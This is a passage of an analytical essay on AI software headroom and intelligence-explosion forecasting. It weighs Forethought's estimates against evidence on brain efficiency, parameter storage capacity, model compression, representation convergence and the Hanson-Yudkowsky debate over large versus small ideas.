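The largest item comes from the rule that a network should train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. If synapses are parameters and a person takes in one piece of data a second for 30 years, the brain has 10¹⁴ parameters but only 10⁹ pieces of data. It would need two million times as much data to fit the rule. Tamay Besiroglu calculated for Forethought that a network with a better balance of parameters and data could reach the same performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

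The estimated saving of about 80,000-fold deserves little trust. Under Chinchilla's scaling law, with the 2022 constants, a brain-sized network trained on so little data would do no better than one with about 250 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens. The smaller network would be a sixth of the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model that often drifted off topic within a page. If the law applied to brains, people would be no cleverer than that network. The estimate also rests on an arbitrary choice of one piece of data a second. Assuming ten a second would reduce the saving to about 1,200-fold, if the brain's total computation stays at 10²⁴ FLOP.

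Forethought acknowledges that brains may follow a completely different scaling law, so the item has to rely on the simpler argument that people die after a few decades and would presumably learn more if they could study for thousands of years. This is plausible, but it doesn't justify choosing 100,000 over 100.

The two other items about data are its relevance and its quality. Someone who becomes an expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on relevant study, and much less during childhood, when they also study subjects like poetry and history. An outstanding teacher can explain in an hour what a student might need a week to work out, and AI systems could prepare lessons that show how to do things better than any person can. These items overlap, since a better lesson is partly one with less irrelevant material. They also overlap with the shortage of data, because time spent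 on irrelevant subjects matters less to a learner who has a thousand years to study.

Physical constraints limited the learning methods that evolution could use. Signals in the brain travel slowly across three dimensions. A synapse changes according to what happens near it, while the standard training method for AI adjusts every parameter according to its effect on the final answer. An artificial neural network can also use the same parameters in many places, which a brain can't do. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, so a person who recognises a face in a fifth of a second has time for at most about 200 sequential steps. Evolution could not have achieved that speed with a method that needed 10,000 sequential steps, however few operations it took in total.

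Today's AI systems are free of the brain's biological constraints, yet they still learn less efficiently than people. Either those constraints limit the brain less than they appear to, or AI has other faults that outweigh the advantage of avoiding them. Chips also have constraints, especially in moving data to and from memory. Evolution could also adapt the brain's hardware and learning method to each other, while improvements in software alone must work with existing chips.

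For human variation, Forethought suggests that combining all the gene variants that help people think might raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. Nobody has seen such a person, and IQ scores have no clear meaning that far above the average. The next item covers everything else a designer might do better than blind evolution. Forethought's example is a giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. Better gene variants would presumably work partly by improving the brain's learning algorithm, so these two items may count some of the same gains. The last item, communication, concerns how well a team works together, not how much computation it takes to train one member.

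In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a reader asked why the range for a better learning algorithm was 3 to 30 rather than 300 or three million. Davidson agreed that this estimate was "especially ungrounded". He had interviewed people about possible improvements, asked them to guess how large they would be, and had others review the results. He thought a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

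Davidson still thought the list was some evidence, because the interviews turned up several large improvements when they might have turned up none. The list seems a reasonable argument that the brain is not the best possible learner, but the numbers attached to it are mostly guesses.

### The final range

Forethought considered 14 orders of magnitude extremely high and worried about counting some gains twice, so it cut the top of the range to 10. Adding the gap between the AI and the brain gives the final figure:

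- from 2 + 4 = 6 orders of magnitude
- to 6 + 10 = 16 orders of magnitude

The earlier version used the same range of 4 to 10 for the distance above the brain and added a fixed gap of five below it, for a total of 9 to 15.

The cut is a judgement that people can reasonably disagree with. One reader of the paper noticed that the original list added up to 14, not the 12 Davidson had written, but did not think 14 was too high for technology at its limits. The reader pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that early transistors were much worse than anything evolution had produced, so they had more room to improve than a learner that already matches the brain.

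The range for the total comes from adding up the ends of the items' ranges, so the total is 4 only if every item is at its lowest and 14 only if every item is at its highest. If the items were independent and every value within each range equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the total would average 9 and would fall between about 7 and 11 four times out of five. Forethought's cut lowers the middle of the range to 7. But the items probably aren't independent, because the same small group of people guessed them all. If those people tend to overrate what better design can do, they will have overrated every item, so the wide range is safer than the narrow one.

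Forethought's sixteen orders of magnitude mean that 10²⁸ FLOP could produce a system as capable as 10⁴⁴ FLOP would with the original software. They don't mean that 10¹² FLOP could produce an expert researcher, which no method could do, since that is only enough computation to train a network with a million parameters on about 170,000 tokens. The gap between the AI and the brain, however, compares how much computation each needs to reach the same ability. Adding the two distances works only if a gain in efficiency is equally large at every level of ability, and the experiments with transformers and LSTMs show that this isn't always true.

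This also affects how we should compare the estimate with history. Forethought notes that Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude over three years, and found no example of a much larger gain. This is weaker evidence against an estimate of 16 than it looks, because the computation needed for a fixed ability must eventually reach a minimum. Davidson conceded in the comments that this weakened his argument. A fairer test would be how much more a modern developer can do with the computation that trained GPT-2, but nobody seems to have measured that.

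### Whether people are already near a limit

François Chollet thinks people are much closer to the ceiling on intelligence than Forethought does. In posts from March 2026, quoted in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning how efficiently a learner turns experience into the ability to deal with new situations. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

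Chollet conceded that clever people are not quite at the upper limit of intelligence. He also expects machines to have faster processing, more working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of these benefits from external tools.

If Chollet is right, the gap of two to six orders of magnitude between the AI and the brain would remain, because it exists only if the AI learns less efficiently than people do. The items about data would mostly hold too, since even a perfect learner learns more from a good textbook than from a bad one. His view mainly casts doubt on the items about human variation and a better learning algorithm, which together contribute only one to two and a half orders of magnitude. His ratio also measures sample efficiency, so a brain could be close to his bound and still waste computation.

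Smith finds Chollet's idea plausible for some kinds of thinking. He suggests that people may already be about as good as anyone can be at choosing a film or a place for lunch. He also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that chance limits how well anyone can do many important tasks, and that AI won't forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people. But software could still become more efficient where accuracy is limited. If nobody can forecast elections correctly more than 80% of the time, software might still reach 80% with a thousandth of the computation. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more relevant to how useful the extra capability would be.

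In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell objects that people are well adapted only to the problems their ancestors faced. He cites the no-free-lunch theorem, but the theorem has little bearing on a world with patterns. His point about working memory is stronger. A person can write 500 variables in a notebook but can think about only around seven at once, so the notebook doesn't help them see a pattern that involves all 500. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which succeeded after researchers with supercomputers had spent decades on the problem.

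AlphaFold shows that a design without our working memory can find patterns that people can't find unaided. This doesn't quite refute Chollet, since people built AlphaFold and use it as a tool. It also learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already determined, so it isn't an example of learning from little data. But if many scientific problems are like protein folding, human learning is further from optimal than Chollet's ball analogy suggests.

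Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* supports the same conclusion with an argument from human evolution. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a baby's large head makes birth dangerous. Yet our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection would not have kept favoring larger brains if the benefits of better thinking had fallen off steeply between ape-like minds and ours, and he saw no reason why a steep decline should begin exactly at the human level.

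A commenter on *Brain Efficiency*, an essay about the brain's physical limits, argued that humans were the first species clever enough to build a technological civilisation. On evolution's timescale, civilisation began almost as soon as it was possible, so we should expect human intelligence to be near the minimum needed for it rather than near the maximum possible for minds.

These arguments make it unlikely that the ceiling is just above us, but they don't show whether it is one order of magnitude away or ten. Natural selection favors having more surviving children, and a slightly cleverer ape may have done well mainly by outwitting other apes. Brains also stopped growing long ago. Difficult births and the need for more food may explain that, but the fossil record would look the same if the benefits of larger brains had declined.

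### Energy efficiency and algorithms

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) makes the most detailed case that the brain is close to its physical limits. He reasons that if the brain uses a million times more energy than physics requires, chips that match it could still become a million times more efficient, and an intelligence explosion might compress that progress into a short time. If the brain wastes little energy, chips that match it will already have made most of the possible gains, and later progress should be slower.

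Cannell estimates the minimum power the brain needs by working out what its synapses and wiring require. A synapse does something like multiplying two numbers. He calculates that doing this with 8-bit precision requires moving about 100,000 charged particles, because with fewer the random noise would be too large. For all the brain's synapses, this takes between 0.1 and 1 watt. Sending signals reliably along the wiring takes about another watt. He puts the brain's actual consumption at around 10 watts and concludes that it is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a device of its size. He also attributes the brain's slowness to energy limits, since a brain that ran at the speed of a computer chip would need about a million times the power and would become hotter than the surface of the sun.

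Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain's energy efficiency is about six orders of magnitude below the physical limit, and Davidson's rough calculation gave a similar figure. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. The brain performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, based on 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and 20 watts. The disagreement is largely about whether the wiring and the noisy particles are necessary for the computation.

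*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's physics. In the discussion of it, Cannell accepted that he should speak of limits for conventional computation, because a computer that could run its steps backwards would not have to use energy to erase bits. No one has built a practical one. David Wolpert, who proved the no-free-lunch theorems, also expects neurons to be very far from the theoretical limit, because a neuron uses such complicated machinery to send a single bit, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). In support of Cannell, Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, may be about as small as they can get. Wolpert and the article could both be right if evolution perfected the axon but a different kind of wire could do better.

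None of this shows how good the brain's algorithms are. Two pocket calculators with identical chips can differ greatly in efficiency if one of them multiplies 4,000 by 6,000 by adding up 6,000 copies of 4,000. It may waste no energy on any single addition, but nearly all of the additions are unnecessary. Cannell says his essay does not directly address how well the brain's learned algorithms suit important tasks. One commenter objected that he had shown only that the brain is efficient at being itself. Another pointed out that a bird travels a long way on few calories, but a plane gets to London sooner and can burn cheap fuel.

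Cannell replied that, given biology's record, an undiscovered algorithm is unlikely to be far better than both brains and neural networks. That may be true of functions such as vision, which evolution has refined in animals for hundreds of millions of years. The argument is less convincing for mathematics or programming, which our ancestors did not need.

Forethought leaves energy out of its estimate of software headroom. It separately counts about six further orders of magnitude from more efficient chips and another five from making more chips with the energy available on Earth.

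Cannell's own view implies that AI could improve a lot on existing chips. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, he wrote that AI was limited by knowledge of algorithms. He thought that if researchers learned the brain's remaining secrets, about a thousand GPUs could run a thousand brain-sized minds and give them a human lifetime of training in about a month. A thousand GPUs of that period would perform roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP in a month, about a thousandth of the computation in the largest training runs of 2026.

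## How efficiently current models store and organise knowledge

AI models may need more computation than people to learn the same skills partly because they store what they learn wastefully. Researchers can check for waste more directly in a model than in a brain, because they can read every parameter, delete some and measure how much worse the model performs. They have found plenty of waste, but removing it from a trained model is much easier than training a model without it.

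A transformer's facts are spread across its parameters. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through dozens of layers. In each layer, an attention step first copies information between tokens, so that after "the capital of France" the last vector combines "capital" with "France". A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then multiplies this vector by one grid of parameters, suppresses some of the results, and multiplies the rest by another grid. In effect, the first grid detects a key, such as the capital of France, and the second adds a value that makes "Paris" more probable as the next token. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) counts a fact as stored if the MLP's output matches the right answer better than any other answer. Each parameter contributes to many facts, so deleting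 a single parameter rarely erases a fact.

### What counts as a good representation

The best representation could be the one that takes the fewest bits, the one that makes answers easiest to retrieve, or the one that works best on new cases. Division modulo 97, a common test for small networks, shows how these aims can conflict. It uses only the numbers from 0 to 96, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which is one more than 97. A table of the answers to all 9,312 problems takes about 61,000 bits and gives any answer in one step. A program that tries every number until one works might take a few hundred bits and would also solve new problems, but it could need 97 attempts to find an answer.

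Dugan and colleagues found a similar conflict inside transformers. Spreading out the vectors that represent the answers let them fit more facts into an MLP of a given size. But the MLP's output then became more sensitive to small changes in its input, and the surrounding network could retrieve a smaller share of the stored facts.

The brain appears to store very little information for its size. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory tests that an adult remembers about a billion bits, or about one bit for every 100,000 of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. His estimate leaves out skills such as seeing and walking, but even a much higher figure would make the brain look wasteful. Yet people generalise from far fewer examples than language models do, so how densely a system stores facts is a poor guide to how well it learns.

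### How many bits a parameter holds

To measure how much models store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people. They gave each one a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and trained language models on short biographies of them. Because the details were random, a model could learn them only by memorising them. One person's details come to about 48 bits, not counting the name. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum amount of information it must have stored.

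Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than the estimated contents of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, the model itself takes up 14 gigabytes, or 112 billion bits, which is eight times as much as the knowledge it could hold.

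Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the parameters of trained models to fewer bits. Rounding to 8 bits did not reduce the amount of knowledge stored, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

| Bits per parameter in memory | Parameters in 14 gigabytes | Knowledge per parameter | Total knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 billion | 2 bits | 14 billion bits |
| 8 | 14 billion | 2 bits | 28 billion bits |
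| 4 | 28 billion | 0.7 bits | 20 billion bits |

The 8-bit version makes the best use of memory. A perfect design could hold at most four times as much, since an 8-bit parameter cannot hold more than 8 bits. Storing facts more densely therefore offers less than a tenfold improvement, and some of the remaining space is presumably needed for skills.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure using a purer test of memory. They trained small transformers on strings of 64 random tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried exactly 11 bits. As they added strings, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so nearly all the extra space went unused.

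The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on the task. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), transformers that had to memorise random labels held only about 0.8 bits per parameter. All such measurements are lower bounds on capacity, because better training might fit more into the same network.

Theory also suggests that storage is already fairly efficient. The number of parameters needed to store facts grows at least in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the number of possible answers. Dugan and colleagues designed MLPs that achieve this rate of growth under favourable conditions, and trained MLPs showed the same rate in their tests. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) extends the proof to an MLP combined with attention. But these results leave the constant factor open, and needing ten times as many parameters would greatly increase spending on chips.

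There may be more waste in how models learn facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much useless text, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful knowledge. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, like the name of a reliable website, reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold, a tenfold improvement from a change that takes almost no effort. Real models probably have less to gain, because developers already filter their data heavily and the loss was only 1.3-fold when each useful fact appeared 1,000 times.

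### Shrinking a trained model

Besides rounding parameters, another way to make a finished model smaller is pruning, which deletes parameters, usually the ones whose removal changes the output least. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh removed half the parameters of a 175-billion-parameter model without retraining it, and its predictions became only slightly worse. In 2024 Andrey Gromov and colleagues deleted whole layers from open models and briefly retrained what was left. Scores on question-answering tests hardly fell until they had removed a large fraction of the layers, in some models nearly half. The researchers suggested that training makes poor use of the deeper layers, or that the shallower ones hold most of the knowledge.

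Tests can miss what a model loses when it is compressed. Gromov and colleagues relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, which require much less than writing an explanation. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small models, after extreme rounding, still wrote rare words that they could no longer define, so a compressed model can lose knowledge and still sound as fluent as before.

A network that works without most of its parameters may still have needed them to learn. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained small image-recognition networks, deleted 80% to 90% of the parameters, and reset the rest to their starting values. When they trained these smaller networks again, the networks did as well as the full ones. With new random starting values, the same smaller networks learned more slowly and were less accurate. The researchers could find the smaller networks and the starting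 values that worked only by training the full networks first.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, has the same limitation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of training an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47% on a school mathematics contest when trained by trial and error, and 73% when trained instead to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The small model had enough capacity to score 73%, but DeepSeek's trial-and-error training did not reach that score without a larger model to copy.

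Compression saves computation mainly when people run a model, not when they train it. Developers already use all these compression methods, so the first human-level AI will probably have been compressed before anyone measures its headroom. A finding that a model still works after losing half its parameters therefore does not automatically add a factor of two to the estimate. It would count as headroom only if developers could train the smaller network directly, or had not yet compressed the model they were measuring from.

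### The densing law

New small models keep matching older large ones. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by a group at Tsinghua University, measures this with "capability density". If a model with 4 billion parameters performs as well as a reference model with 8 billion would, its density is 2. The group fitted a trend to 29 open models and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, according to the summary in *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026). At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a fixed capability would shrink 12-fold every year.

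This rate cannot have continued for long if we take it literally, because ten doublings over 33 months would let a model with 70 million parameters match a 2023 model with 70 billion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports a smaller gain. A 2026 model with 7 billion parameters matches a 2023 model with 70 billion on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. A tenfold reduction in three years means halving the size about every 11 months. This is a minimum rate, because the newer model may be better than the older one, but Li also notes that models with 135 or 270 million parameters score near random on harder tests.

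Density also doesn't measure how much computation a model uses in training or in answering questions. A small model trained on ten times as much text counts as denser, although it took more computation to train. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they may use far more computation per question than an older model of the same size.

Li's main finding is that models of a fixed size are improving at only some abilities. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year an obscure museum opened, and tested open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A tenfold increase in size raised scores by about 16 percentage points. If density had doubled as the law predicts, models of a fixed size would have gained about 1.3 points a month. They gained 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On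 GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they gained about 2 points a month.

Some of the gain in science may come from test questions that leaked into training data. Li also dropped questions that a more capable reference model missed and a less capable one answered correctly, which makes the link between size and knowledge look stronger. Still, the contrast is large, and it agrees with the capacity measurements. A fact that nobody can derive takes a certain number of bits in any design, but a better design can express a skill in fewer bits.

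### Whether models converge on one representation

If all good models organised knowledge in nearly the same way, they might be approaching a single best way. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even between models trained on images and models trained on text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes their test as whether models place similar items close together. They gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared which items each model placed nearest to a given one. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the best agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

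*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models' representations converge overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what they are converging to. The evidence also depends on how similarity is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected similarity scores for chance similarity, which grows with model size. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater overall similarity in larger models then largely disappeared. Larger models still agreed more about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart they were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the overall trend, because it was applied to the highest score among many pairs of layers.

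Even complete convergence would not prove that the shared representation is good. Most of these models learned by similar methods from much the same internet data, so they could share faults. The measurements also compare which inputs each model represents as similar, and two models could match on that while computing their representations in very different ways.

### The skull experiment

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks with the same output and very different internals. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of 15. Each picture was the output of a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour, and one line of pictures led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent, the standard training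 method, to teach a second network with the same architecture to draw the same skull.

Each neuron's activity depends on the position in the picture, so it can also be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons handle features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single parameter can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the other network, the patterns are disorderly and become symmetrical only at the output, and changing a parameter distorts the whole face.

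Kumar and colleagues call the disorderly kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network has separate mechanisms for one idea, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. They suspect large language models have the same problem. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge could mean either that it has a single mechanism for counting or that its many separate ones cover more cases.

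The skull experiment is limited evidence about language models. The network trained by gradient descent had to reproduce only one picture, so there was no advantage in representing the two halves of the face as versions of the same thing. Symmetry might be useful to a network that had to draw a million skulls. The Picbreeder network also inherited its symmetry from earlier pictures that people had chosen. When researchers used the same evolutionary method to reproduce a chosen picture directly, it too produced bloated networks, so the route to a picture may matter more than the algorithm. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) re-examined the comparison and found that gradient descent can reach well-organised solutions, but only within a narrow range of network depths and patterns of connection.

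A different training signal can also help. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network that tries to compress the first network's internal activity and then rebuild it. Penalising the first network when the rebuilding fails pushes it towards regular patterns. They tested this on division modulo 97, using half of the problems for training. An ordinary small transformer memorised the training half within about 1,000 steps but typically took 98,000 to solve the other half, compared with 8,000 when the second network was added.

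That version needs a reserved place for every possible input, which is impossible for language. A version without this requirement took 13,000 steps, still 7.5 times fewer. Both figures count only training steps, not the second network's computation. But the experiment shows that a standard architecture can learn much faster when something encourages it to organise its knowledge. It doesn't show whether this holds for large models, whose data already contains many different examples of most ideas.

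### Tests on language models

Two 2026 studies looked for disorder in how real language models store knowledge and came to different conclusions. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracked 230 facts through the training of an open model with 7 billion parameters, testing each fact in six formats, such as multiple choice and filling in a blank. If the model kept one copy of each fact, once it could answer correctly in one format it should also have been able to in any other format it had mastered. In 48% of 1,031 cases, it couldn't. A model with 32 billion parameters failed in 50% of cases.

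This probably overstates the problem, because the researchers counted a format as mastered once the model could reliably answer questions about a quarter of the facts in it, so some failures may reflect weak skill with the format. But they found small groups of parameters tied to one fact in one format. In one set of tests, switching off such a group cut accuracy on the fact in that format by 29% to 89%, but by no more than 8% in other formats. If a model stored six copies of everything it knows, merging them would reduce the storage needed by at most a factor of six.

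Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, found better organisation in programming. They recorded a model's internal activity when it received requests for the same function in different programming languages. They subtracted one record from another to get an adjustment that represented only the function, and made similar adjustments for each language. When they added a function adjustment and a language adjustment to a prompt that specified neither, the model usually wrote working code for that function in that language. This worked in Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, two families of small open models from 2026, so those models represent what a program does separately from the language it is in.

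These models were chosen because they did best out of 26 in an earlier test, and the experiment used only four programming tasks, all of which the models could already do. In an artificial version of the experiment, two transformers predicted equally well, but combining adjustments succeeded 99% of the time in one and 9% in the other. Low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that this kind of organisation appears, although the second transformer may have kept the information somewhere the adjustments didn't reach.

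It is also hard to tell whether two tasks share a mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that even unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, use many of the same large components. The differences between tasks showed up only at the level of single neurons. Current models seem to use shared mechanisms for some skills, such as programming, but to store copies of many facts in scattered places. Nobody has measured how much computation better organisation would save.

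### The reversal curse

The best-known sign of poorly organised facts is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model that learns "A is B" in training often can't answer a question that starts from B. When they asked GPT-4 about many celebrities and their parents, it correctly answered 79% of questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% of reversed ones such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" In experiments with invented people, models that had learned a fact in one direction did no better than chance in the other. But they could easily reverse a statement given in the prompt, so the fault lies in how training stores facts in the parameters rather than in the model's ability to reason about them.

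Not every sentence can be reversed, so a fair test has to use the inverse of the relation, such as "parent of" for "child of", as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. Masked diffusion models learn by filling in hidden words anywhere in a text, so they practise predicting the beginning of a sentence from its end as well as the end from the beginning. Other researchers keep the usual left-to-right design and change the training data, for instance by adding reversed text. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes another remedy for left-to-right models.

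Developers can therefore reduce the reversal curse, which is not a fixed limit of neural networks. It is less clear whether the remedies teach a model that the two directions are one fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) questions this, and a model might instead store each fact twice. That would at most double the space needed for facts, so fixing the curse would add little to headroom unless the fix also improved generalisation elsewhere.

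### A small core without the facts

If skills can be compressed and facts can't, a designer could leave out most of the facts. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed a "cognitive core", a small model with little encyclopaedic knowledge that can still reason, use tools and look things up. He guessed that about a billion parameters might eventually be enough. He thinks today's models are so large mainly because they have to memorise training data that is full of rubbish, and that memorising less could help them generalise better.

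The capacity measurements make his figure more plausible. Landauer estimated that an adult remembers a billion bits, which would fit into half a billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues also found that their models memorised ordinary text until their capacity was full, and only then began to learn patterns that applied to new text. A smaller memory might therefore push a model to learn general rules.

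But it may not be possible to separate skills from facts so cleanly. A doctor who had to look up every symptom would not know which diseases to consider, and the results from Elhelo and colleagues suggest that models mix what they know with the ways people ask for it. Li's data shows that models of a fixed size are getting better at reasoning, but those models still contain many facts. Nobody has yet built a billion-parameter core that reasons as well as the largest models, and the first one might well have to learn from a much larger model.

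A core would also save less computation than its size suggests. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but as a mixture of experts it uses only about 37 billion for each token. Li found that a model's total parameters predict its factual knowledge better than the number it uses per token, so such models already store many facts without using all their parameters at every step. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with an equally capable core of a billion parameters would cut memory by a factor of 671 but computation per token by a factor of only about 37, and looking up the missing facts would offset some of the saving in computation.

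## Whether better architectures come from a few large ideas or many small ones

The waste in current models suggests that better designs exist, but a forecaster also needs to know what it would take to find them. One new idea might remove most of the waste, or removing it might take thousands of changes that each save a percent or two. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in 2008 and in a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges.

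### Insights against content

Yudkowsky thought only a few deep insights into the nature of intelligence were missing. He compared what was already explained in an encyclopedia of cognitive science with what was left open, and guessed that about ten remained: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand." His example of an insight of this size was Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of causality. A small team that found the last of these insights might build a program that knew almost nothing at first but learned so well that it soon overtook the rest of the world.

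Yudkowsky drew his main evidence from biology. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it apparently junk, so the brain's design can't be very long. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about five million years ago, which he considered too recent for evolution to have built much new machinery. The two species' brains also have almost the same regions, yet only humans do science. He concluded that a modest change in architecture can outweigh millions of years of accumulated skill.

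Hanson thought a mind's power comes mostly from the content it has accumulated. He compared minds to New York. Planners could build a city in the desert with better streets and subways, but few people would move there, because New York's value lies in its people and the thousands of particular things they do. In *Is The City-ularity Near?*, Hanson adds that nobody understands a city or a mind well enough to redesign all of it at once. The parts depend on one another in too many ways, so the best way to improve either is a piece at a time.

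Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, argues that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees because language let them accumulate discoveries. Culture brings little benefit until a species can support enough of it, and then it brings a great deal. A small biological change could therefore have had enormous effects without making the brain's architecture much better.

Hanson also relied on the history of technology, in which most of the value has come from many small improvements. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the first computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart planned to use his team's tools to build better tools, and those to build better ones still. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team never became radically more productive than its rivals. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future to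 see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of users.

Language models have since partly supported each man's view. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, but systems that learn for themselves have far surpassed it. A single general architecture, the transformer, now handles law, chemistry and programming, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. But transformers can do this only after training on trillions of words of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense. They also need data centres full of chips, whereas Yudkowsky imagined a first working AI running on a 2 GHz processor.

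### Jumps and missing gears

The number of ideas determines whether developers use up headroom smoothly or in jumps. Suppose headroom is a factor of 10,000. Four ideas that each improve efficiency tenfold would use it up, and so would about 97 ideas that each improve it by 10%. If researchers find one large idea a year in the first case and 24 small ones a year in the second, the headroom lasts about four years either way.

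However, discoveries don't arrive at regular intervals. If they come at random, a typical year in the second case brings 19 to 29 small ideas, which together multiply performance by 6 to 16. In the first case, more than a third of years bring no improvement, and about a quarter bring a hundredfold improvement or more. Extending last year's trend would therefore predict the next year reasonably well with small ideas and very badly with large ones. Progress is fast in both cases, though, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* warns against confusing fast progress with sudden progress.

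The size of ideas also affects how far one company can get ahead. Hanson pointed out that a company may have thirty small insights its rivals lack, but the rivals will have thirty of their own, so the advantages mostly cancel out. One insight that matters more than all the others doesn't cancel out this way, but it can still leak, or its discoverers can give it away. For example, Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year.

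A small idea can also have a large effect if the other parts of a system need it to work. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives two separate reasons why the last step to human-level AI might be big. There may be few breakthroughs left, so that each is a large part of the whole task. Or the last piece may be a "missing gear", without which the other parts don't work. The post's example is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer. A simulation that is 99% finished presumably can't do 99% of what a person can. A comment quoted in *Missing gear for intelligence* makes the same point about machines, where removing a few simple gears that make up 2% of the mass can reduce performance by far more than 2%. Hanson's account of language and culture also describes a missing gear, so his view doesn't rule out jumps completely.

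The modelling project behind the post tried to estimate how many breakthroughs remain. It counts three major approaches in the history of AI (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps thirty sizeable breakthroughs within them. It classes up to nine more breakthroughs as "few" and 10 to 100 as an intermediate number, which puts Yudkowsky's guess of ten on the boundary. The project says it has no settled definition of a breakthrough. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who named four that were still needed, including understanding language. Models have since become very good at that, mainly through larger versions of an architecture that already existed, so even experts may think a new idea is needed when more computation would be enough.

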